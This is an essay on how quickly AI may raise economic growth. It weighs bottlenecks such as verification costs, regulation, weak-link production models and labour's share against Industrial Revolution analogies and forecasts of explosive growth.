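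AI agents can do some of the work of fitting AI into a firm, such as connecting old databases, writing missing software and drafting instructions for staff. This has no precedent in steam or electricity, since a steam engine could not redesign a mill. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. The newer tasks are harder, but they all have answers that someone can check.

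How much time agents save depends on what else the reorganisation involves. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 working days to adopt AI: 600 for software and data, and 400 for persuading managers, training staff and trying out new procedures. If agents cut the 600 days to 60, the total falls to 460, so the firm finishes a little over twice as fast. Even if the software work took no time, the other 400 days would remain.

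### Why adoption is slow where errors are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption means using software, which takes much longer than making it available. People have to change their habits and learn which mistakes to watch for. Much of a firm's knowledge is also tacit, meaning that staff have it from experience and nobody has written it down. An AI system can't learn it just by reading documents, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, may need its own period of trial and error.

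Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of the systems relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They give safety as a major reason, because it is harder to predict how a complicated model will behave outside the laboratory.

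Their main example is a tool from the company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

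Self-driving cars are a better test of whether software avoids Britain's delay, because their software is as easy to copy as any other. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but they took more than two decades. Losing a chess game hurts no one, but a driving mistake can, so developers could put the cars into harder traffic only gradually.

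These examples show that the risk of serious errors can delay software for a long time, but they don't show how much of the economy has the same problem. Many office tasks are closer to chess than to driving, because people can try something, see that it failed and try again. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. It argues that AI's effects could well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI like earlier technologies.

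### Frey's verification tax

Frey expects the bottleneck with AI to be checking its work. A spreadsheet does its arithmetic correctly even when some of its numbers are wrong, but a language model can produce a false statement that only someone who knows the subject will catch. Frey calls the time spent checking the "verification tax".

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a court filing. If AI drafts it in half an hour and checking takes three hours, the lawyer works nearly three times as fast. But if the lawyer has to trace every citation and reconstruct the argument, checking might take ten hours, and using AI would be slower than writing the filing from scratch. Lawyers have reason to check carefully. In April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for an emergency motion with invented citations, which opposing lawyers spotted before the firm did.

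How much AI helps depends on the task. In customer support, where the work is standardised and answers are fairly easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. Novices gained much more, and the most experienced workers gained little. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI, largely because they spent time writing prompts, waiting, and correcting the results. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so it is poor evidence of what programmers gain now, though it is better evidence that people can adopt an impressive tool and still lose time.

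Checking models' answers should take less time as the models become more reliable. A firm that has to read every answer when one in ten is bad can read a sample when only one in a thousand is. Frey replies that mistakes are also becoming more damaging, because agents now move money, change code and delete files. If errors become ten times rarer but each does twenty times as much damage, the expected loss doubles.

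Frey also worries that firms using AI for first drafts may hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, who would otherwise have become the experts who can spot subtle errors.

British mill owners had no comparable problem with steam. They could see whether the engine was turning the machinery, even if they weren't engineers.

### When the law requires a person

Some delays depend little on what the technology can do. Frey mentions a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research. If that check takes three hours for a filing that used to take ten, no improvement in the model can make the lawyer more than about 3.3 times as fast.

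Dourado gives the example of railways, where the Biden administration opposed cutting freight train crews by even one person. A railway that automated its trains under such a rule would still pay the same wages. Rules like this can last for decades, but a government can repeal them quickly, so they are harder to predict than the cost of an engine.

Other rules allow AI but require evidence that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. Collecting this evidence delays adoption, but the delay may be worthwhile for a tool like Epic's.

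### Dourado on the size of the exposed industries

Dourado's larger argument is that even rapid growth in a small industry adds little to total output, which resembles the explanation of why cotton did so little for British growth before 1830. The industry that Dourado thought AI was certain to disrupt was media, which makes up perhaps 2% of world GDP. Doubling its output would give a one-time increase in world output of about 2%. Even that may overstate the benefit, since people already have far more to read and watch than they have time for.

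The big industries have other problems. Dourado argues that housing in major cities is expensive mainly because of limits on what people may build, and that medical progress is slow partly because the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Despite the internet, American estate agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes in 2023.

The list of exposed industries now looks much too short. AI writes software, answers customers' questions and drafts legal documents, and people do similar work in the offices of hospitals, builders and railways. The point about housing is harder to answer. If homes are expensive because a city allows too few of them, a builder who saves money on office work will not make homes much cheaper.

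A reply in *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* suggests that computing capacity could act like a growing workforce. Output might then grow as fast as companies can build chips, even if productivity stagnated in all of Dourado's big industries. That depends on the value of additional mental work when the supply of everything else stays the same.

### Jones's weak links

The economist Charles Jones has tried to measure this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He starts from the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link: producing almost anything takes many different tasks, and doing one brilliantly doesn't make up for failing at another. He observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can solve a set of equations almost instantly, but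 somebody still has to decide which equations to solve.

A simple case shows how strict the limit can be. Divide all the tasks in an economy into two halves, A and B, and suppose that total output is their harmonic mean:

$$Y = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{B}}$$

Both halves start at 1, so output is also 1. Now let AI increase the amount of A while B stays the same.

| Amount of A | Amount of B | Total output |
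|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 |

If the tasks in A become completely free, output doubles and then stops rising unless B improves. Most of the gain comes early, so raising productivity in A from 10 to 100 adds much less than raising it from 1 to 10. After that, if B improves by 1% a year, the whole economy grows by 1% a year, however capable the machines in A become.

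British cotton met a similar limit, since hand weaving kept the price of cloth from falling as fast as the price of yarn.

The doubling assumes that B gets no extra workers. If half the workforce had been doing A, and all of them moved to B and did it as well as the workers already there, B would double and total output would reach 4. In practice, a redundant accountant can't become an electrician in a week. The extra output therefore depends heavily on how easily people can change jobs, which has nothing to do with how good the AI is.

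Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for the gain when some tasks become free and nothing else changes:

$$\text{new output} \div \text{old output} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here s is those tasks' share of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. At 0.5, the formula gives the harmonic-mean result above, and at 1 or more, making any task free would make output infinite. The table shows the rise in GDP for different values.

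| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, if it is a third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive work, if it is half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3 and give a gain of 18% for a third of GDP, slightly below the formula's result. Conversable Economist reports that Jones's summer 2026 journal article gives a gain of 19% from replacing all cognitive labour, which the article counts as half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same gain with an elasticity of 0.2.

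The results depend heavily on σ. As evidence that it is below 1, Jones and Tonetti cite the share of total income that goes to the owners of computers. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour also find values below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be even lower. Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, use 0.5 and acknowledge that some estimates are above 1.

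But this evidence comes from machines that could each do a limited range of tasks. Making a fixed set of tasks free brings a one-time gain, whereas a technology that keeps learning new tasks keeps removing weak links. Jones and Tonetti's estimates for the American economy also support this. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 and had only improved the machines they already used, they estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

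(That estimate rests on what they call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far businesses had automated them in each year. With automation at half the estimated speed, machines' lead over people in yearly productivity growth could be as small as 0.1 percentage points, against at least 3.6 in the main version.)

When Jones and Tonetti let automation continue, the outcome depends on its speed. In Jones's May 2026 update, if AI continues the historical pattern, income per person is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 15% above by 2060. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches about 7% a year by 2030 and 13% by 2040. So weak links delay fast growth until machines can do nearly everything, but they don't rule it out.

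Weak links also affect who gains. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, on higher pay. Jones thinks this is because radiologists do much more than read scans, and the rest of their work becomes more valuable when scans are easy to read. Uber drivers are in a worse position because a self-driving car does the whole job.

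In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in all other jobs than they would have been. GDP is 1.6% higher in their modest scenario and 8.3% higher in their substantial one. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so today's figures are of little use in judging which is closer to the truth.

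### What robots would change

Robots that could do most physical work would improve the half of the economy that software can't reach. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and the AI industry's bold ones to disagreement about bottlenecks such as physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still do some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

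Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts instead that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. It expects general-purpose robots around the end of the decade and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. Jones could accept much of this reasoning, since growth in his models also speeds up once machines can do almost every task. He and Bayesian Investor disagree mainly about when that will happen.

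The evidence for robots by 2030 is weaker than the evidence for AI that does office work. Bayesian Investor relies largely on METR's measurements and other tests of cognitive tasks, and assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Robots in some research projects have also learned to handle objects skilfully. But self-driving cars, which are robots with a single job, have taken more than 20 years since the US Defense Department's desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model, which is largely why they don't extend it beyond 2030.

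Robots would also bring back some of the delays that software avoids, because somebody has to build, deliver, repair and eventually replace each one. Suppose an economy could use 100 million robots and its factories make one million in the first year. At that rate, building them all would take a century. If production doubles every year, total output passes 100 million in the seventh year. That is very fast by the standards of steam, but much slower than updating a model. Once the robots are in use, however, their owners could improve all of them at once with new software.

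Some industries have less human labour left to replace than one might expect. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness* (2026), mining, farming, commercial aviation and much of manufacturing are already heavily automated. Many mines run trucks without drivers, but a driver's wage is small compared with the cost of fuel and maintenance for a loaded 400-ton truck. If the wage were 10% of the cost of moving the ore, removing the driver would save at most a tenth of that cost. The mine would still pay for fuel, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the main limits on growth after 2030.

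## How much could growth accelerate if AI repeated the Industrial Revolution?

If AI repeated the Industrial Revolution, annual growth in rich countries could rise from about 2% to about 3% or to about 30%, depending on whether we measure the original acceleration in percentage points or as a multiple. Annual growth in British income per person eventually rose by about one percentage point, which made it about 15 times as fast because it had been so close to zero.

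We can't choose which measure to use from past growth rates alone. It is more useful to ask why British growth lasted and whether AI could have a similar effect.

### The fifteenfold argument

British GDP per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. Income takes about 1,000 years to double at the first rate and about 68 at the second. Some people argue that because growth has become 15 times as fast once, we shouldn't rule out another tenfold rise, which would mean growth of about 20% a year.

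In *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu defended this argument in a debate with Clancy, and also pointed to countries that have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, likewise compares Anthropic's extreme scenario with 25 years of growth in China. But China could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, which the richest countries cannot do.

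The fifteenfold figure is also sensitive to small errors, because it comes from dividing by a medieval growth rate close to zero. The table shows how the figure changes if that rate was slightly lower or higher. Only the middle row uses the actual estimate.

| Growth per person, 1252–1652 (% a year) | Total rise over 400 years | Later growth as a multiple | Later growth minus earlier growth (points) |
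|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03 | 13% | 34 | 0.99 |
| 0.07 | 32% | 15 | 0.95 |
| 0.14 | 75% | 7 | 0.88 |

Evidence on incomes in 1252 is too thin to give much confidence in the middle row over the other two. Clark (2014) describes productivity growth before the Industrial Revolution as "close to zero", and dividing later growth by a rate that small can give almost any multiple, though the difference in percentage points barely changes whichever rate is used.

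Neither period includes the classic industrial-revolution years. Growth took about two centuries to rise from the old rate to the new one, so a repeat at the same pace would last into the 2200s. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore assume that AI will match the Industrial Revolution in size and work much faster. Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the slogan "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed" and contrasts it with American growth of 1.75% a year in the first half of 2026.

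### Clancy's calculation

Clancy thinks the analogy with a tenfold acceleration today is misleading, because single years of growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began and are much rarer now.

A tenfold increase from 0.07% annual growth is only 0.7%, and one good harvest could raise income by more than that. Suppose annual growth averaged 0.07% and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (an invented figure). Income would then have grown by more than 0.7% in about 45% of years. In a modern economy where growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a tenfold increase to 20% would be more than seven standard deviations above average. A sceptic in 1700 would therefore have had less reason to find 0.7% growth absurd than a sceptic today has to find 20% absurd.

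Clancy therefore measures the original acceleration against the yearly swings of its time, and applies the same number of standard deviations to growth today:

$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{now}} + \sigma_{\text{now}} \times \frac{g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}}{\sigma_{\text{before}}}$$

Here g is a growth rate and σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. Clancy's answer for the leading economies is about 2.8% a year. Starting from growth of 2%, the formula gives that result if swings today are 84% as large as they used to be:

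$$2.0 + 0.84 \times (1.02 - 0.07) \;\approx\; 2.8$$

The result doesn't depend much on the 84% figure. If swings in growth are half as large now as they were then, the result is 2.5%, and if they are equally large, it is 2.95%. It would be well above 3% only if growth were more erratic now than when it depended on the harvest.

A more serious objection is that a lasting change in growth shouldn't be compared with yearly swings. A good harvest raises income for a year, and an ordinary one brings it back down. Growth of 1% a year for a century makes people 2.7 times as rich, and nobody in 1700 had seen that happen. We could instead compare the change with how much fifty-year averages of growth vary. If those averages varied by 0.2 points before the Industrial Revolution and vary by 0.3 points now (both figures are invented), a repeat would take growth to 3.4%. It would take growth to 20% only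 if modern fifty-year averages varied by 3.8 points, and they clearly don't, since American income per person has grown by a steady 2% a year for 150 years. So Clancy's conclusion still holds over the longer timescale, as long as we measure the change in points rather than as a multiple.

We can test that choice on earlier accelerations. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* gives rough growth rates of 0.01% a year before the Industrial Revolution, 0.1% from about 1750, 1% from about 1870 and 2% in modern times. The table shows the next growth rate someone would have predicted by repeating the previous acceleration, either as a multiple or in percentage points.

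| Prediction made when growth was | Repeating the last multiple | Repeating the last rise in points | What happened |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 2% |

Each method was right once and badly wrong once. Halperin thinks AI forecasts depend mainly on whether people extrapolate from the last 150 years or from the much longer history in which growth accelerated. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that the two groups disagree because of their starting beliefs, and perhaps not because of their beliefs about AI.

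### How Britain escaped the limits of land

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson published an account of British growth in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. They wanted to separate wage increases caused by higher productivity from those caused by having fewer workers per acre of land. If England had the same population in two centuries but higher wages in the later one, productivity had probably risen.

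They found that wages rose before 1600 only when the population fell, so productivity was not growing. Productivity then grew slowly until 1800, and more than twice as fast from 1810 to 1860, at roughly 0.5% a year. Wages rose more in the sixty years after 1800 than in the two hundred years before.

They also used data on land rents and capital, and let the importance of land change over time. The population grew quickly from 1750, so if people had still needed land as much as before, it would have become scarce and rents would have risen sharply. Rents in their data stayed close to flat, which suggests that land mattered less.

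Other estimates disagree about rents but lead to a similar conclusion. Antràs and Voth estimated that real payments per unit of land rose by 0.87% a year between 1800 and 1830. But GDP grew by 1.62% a year, so if the amount of land barely changed, landlords' share of national income fell by about a fifth in thirty years. Crafts's estimated income shares leave land with about 22% of national income in 1770 and 9% in 1860.

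Coal is the most likely reason, because a mine takes up far less land than a forest that supplies the same heat. The economists Fernihough and O'Rourke found in 2020 that being near coalfields drove much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750. Before 1830, steam power was still too small to have freed the economy from the limits of its land, as some people claim it did. But coal was also heating homes and furnaces.

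How much Britain gained by escaping its dependence on land is less clear. The population rose by about 45% between 1750 and 1800, which in medieval times would have cut wages by more than 25%, or nearly 0.8% for each 1% increase in population. At that rate, population growth of 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820 would have reduced wage growth by almost 0.9 percentage points a year. A calculation based on land's 22% share of income gives a reduction of only 0.25 points. On either estimate, escaping from land mainly explains why incomes didn't fall as the population grew. Britain also needed more capital and better methods for incomes to rise by 1% a year.

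### Could AI end the dependence on labour?

Human labour is the main input that rich countries can't easily increase today. If AI could replace labour as coal replaced land, output could grow with the number of computers and machines, however slowly the population grew. So it matters how large the AI industry becomes and how much human labour it still needs.

In a standard growth model, the effect depends on labour's share of national income. If that share stays constant and capital grows in step with output, then in the long run

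$$\text{growth per person} = \frac{\text{TFP growth}}{\text{labour's share}}$$

The table assumes TFP growth of 1.2% a year.

| Labour's share of income | Long-run growth per person (% a year) |
|---:|---:|
| 60% | 2.0 |
| 45% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 12.0 |

Labour's share would have to fall very far before this effect alone produced double-digit growth, and so far in the 2020s the share has not fallen much. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it drops from 60% to 45% while growth reaches 15%, far above the 2.7% in the table. Most of that growth must therefore come from the speed of the change, and much of it would fade once businesses stopped automating new tasks.

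Labour's share of the whole economy might also be slow to change, because AI is still a small industry. The amount of labour AI needs along its supply chain would be an earlier sign, but economists don't yet seem to have good estimates of it. An AI company's own payroll can understate that amount. Suppose the company spends $15 of every $100 in sales on wages and $60 on chips, buildings and electricity. If half of that $60 eventually goes to workers along the supply chain, labour receives $45 of the $100. AI would become independent of labour only if chip factories and power stations also needed very few people.

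Labour may also be harder to replace than land. Britain used land mainly to grow food, fuel and raw materials, whereas people do thousands of different jobs. As people get richer, they may also spend more on work such as health care. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* describes the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that workers will move from tasks AI can do into health care, teaching and skilled trades, where AI helps little. He argues that AI will affect only about 5% of output. That now looks low given how much office work AI can do, but the movement of workers into the remaining jobs does limit growth.

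Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of a transformation at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. Its July 2026 update found no decisive evidence that such a transformation had begun.

### The method of invention

Crafts instead attributed the lasting growth to the "invention of a new method of invention". On this account, the spinning machines mattered less than people having become better at inventing things, which is why electricity, cars and computers followed cotton and steam.

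The land account does not easily explain why growth continued for so long. By 1860 less than a tenth of British income went to land, so reducing the need for it further could bring little gain. Yet growth in the leading economies did not fade. Crafts's account explains this better, but it is harder to test because nobody can measure a method of invention directly. It also doesn't fully explain the estimates of Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, in which productivity began to grow around 1600, long before the famous machines. The two accounts are compatible, because replacing wood with coal required a great deal of invention.

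AI could be another such method. Baily and colleagues, who compared generative AI to both the microscope and the dynamo, found evidence that it improves how researchers observe, analyse, communicate or organise their work.

Suppose technology improves by 1% a year and AI doubles the amount of research. Progress might rise to 2% a year at first. But if researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, the rate will gradually fall again unless research effort keeps growing. Computers have helped researchers for decades without lifting American growth above 2% for long. For a lasting acceleration, AI would have to keep making research more productive, and the best hope for that is AI that improves AI. Jones and Tonetti model a version of this feedback loop, in which automation helps produce new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation.

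### Is AI speeding up research?

If AI saved scientists a tenth of their working hours, and they spent those hours on more research of the same kind, they could do about 11% more research. If TFP growth rose in proportion to research, it would go from 1% a year to perhaps 1.1%.

The gain would be smaller if the extra ideas had to wait for testing. A laboratory may need months to run twenty experiments that AI can suggest in an afternoon.

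Mathematicians don't have that problem, because they don't need a laboratory to check a proof. Moll and Imas point to OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such results show that AI can make original discoveries, but most will affect GDP only if somebody finds a practical use for them.

The loop would have to start in AI research. Much of that work is programming, and Baily and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, finished tasks 56% faster. In METR's later trial, experienced programmers took longer with AI. If programming took half of a researcher's time, even making it instant would at most double the pace of research, because the researcher would still have to think of new methods and wait for experiments to run. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to speed up those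 parts too.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Several people in the AI industry expect double-digit growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% or more within the decade. *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030, Anthropic model forecasts* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark cited a forecast that the American economy could grow from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, or about 10% a year. Clark admitted that the forecast sounds "very outlandish".

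Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich we would be if such forecasts came true before judging the growth rates. The table does this for several of the rates above.

| Growth (% a year) | Times as rich after 15 years |
|---:|---:|
| 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 4.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 30 | 51 |

They think 4–5% is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit rates, but argue that it would take five things at once:

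1. AI and robots automate work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce. If they spend more on human care or on scarce land instead, those parts of the economy hold back the total.
3. Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

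British cotton shows why the second condition matters, because its falling prices held down its share of the economy. Coyle similarly complains that almost all studies of AI focus on how much more people could produce and rarely consider what they would want the extra output for.

The five conditions are closely related. An AI that could automate most jobs could probably automate much of research too, and the profits would attract investment. If each condition had a 70% chance and they were unrelated, the probability that all five hold would be only 17%, but because they are related, the true probability could be much higher.

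The five conditions are also not equally necessary. A single burst of automation could produce double-digit growth for a few years without an explosion in research. The third condition looks easier to meet for a while, because companies could buy much of the extra output themselves, as data centres, power stations and robots. It becomes harder once they have built enough of those and need households to buy what they make.

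Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. That threshold is far above their baseline, so if growth reached 12% a year, they would win the bet even though their argument had failed.

### The case for faster growth

Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth on what would happen if companies could build workers, not on how much growth sped up in Britain. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that growth had sped up in proportion to the size of the world economy, a claim that Garfinkel examined in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* The feedback between output and population broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can buy more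 computers to run more AI workers, some of which can do research. An AI workforce could also grow much faster than a human population.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that automating many tasks in a short time would by itself cause a large jump in output. They weigh nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can do most human work, but think nobody should be highly confident of it.

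Some economists argue that weak links, the tasks AI can't do, will limit growth. The best reply from those who expect explosive growth is that workers can move to those tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in its model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50–70%. The researchers were surprised that so little automation was needed.

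If 30% of tasks became free and everyone who did them moved to the other 70% and were equally productive there, the total gain in output would depend on how easily one task can substitute for another. The yearly gain would also depend on how long the change took.

| Elasticity of substitution | Total gain in output | Extra growth over 4 years (points a year) | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
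| 0.3 | 66% | 14 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 104% | 20 | 7 | 3.6 |

With the lower elasticity, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, a change that takes twenty years adds 2.6 percentage points to ordinary annual growth of 2%, for a total of 4.6%, which is within Moll and Imas's baseline. If the same change takes four years, growth is about 16%, roughly as in Anthropic's extreme scenario. People who agree about what AI will eventually do can therefore disagree by more than ten percentage points about growth if they differ only on how quickly firms will adopt AI and workers will change jobs.
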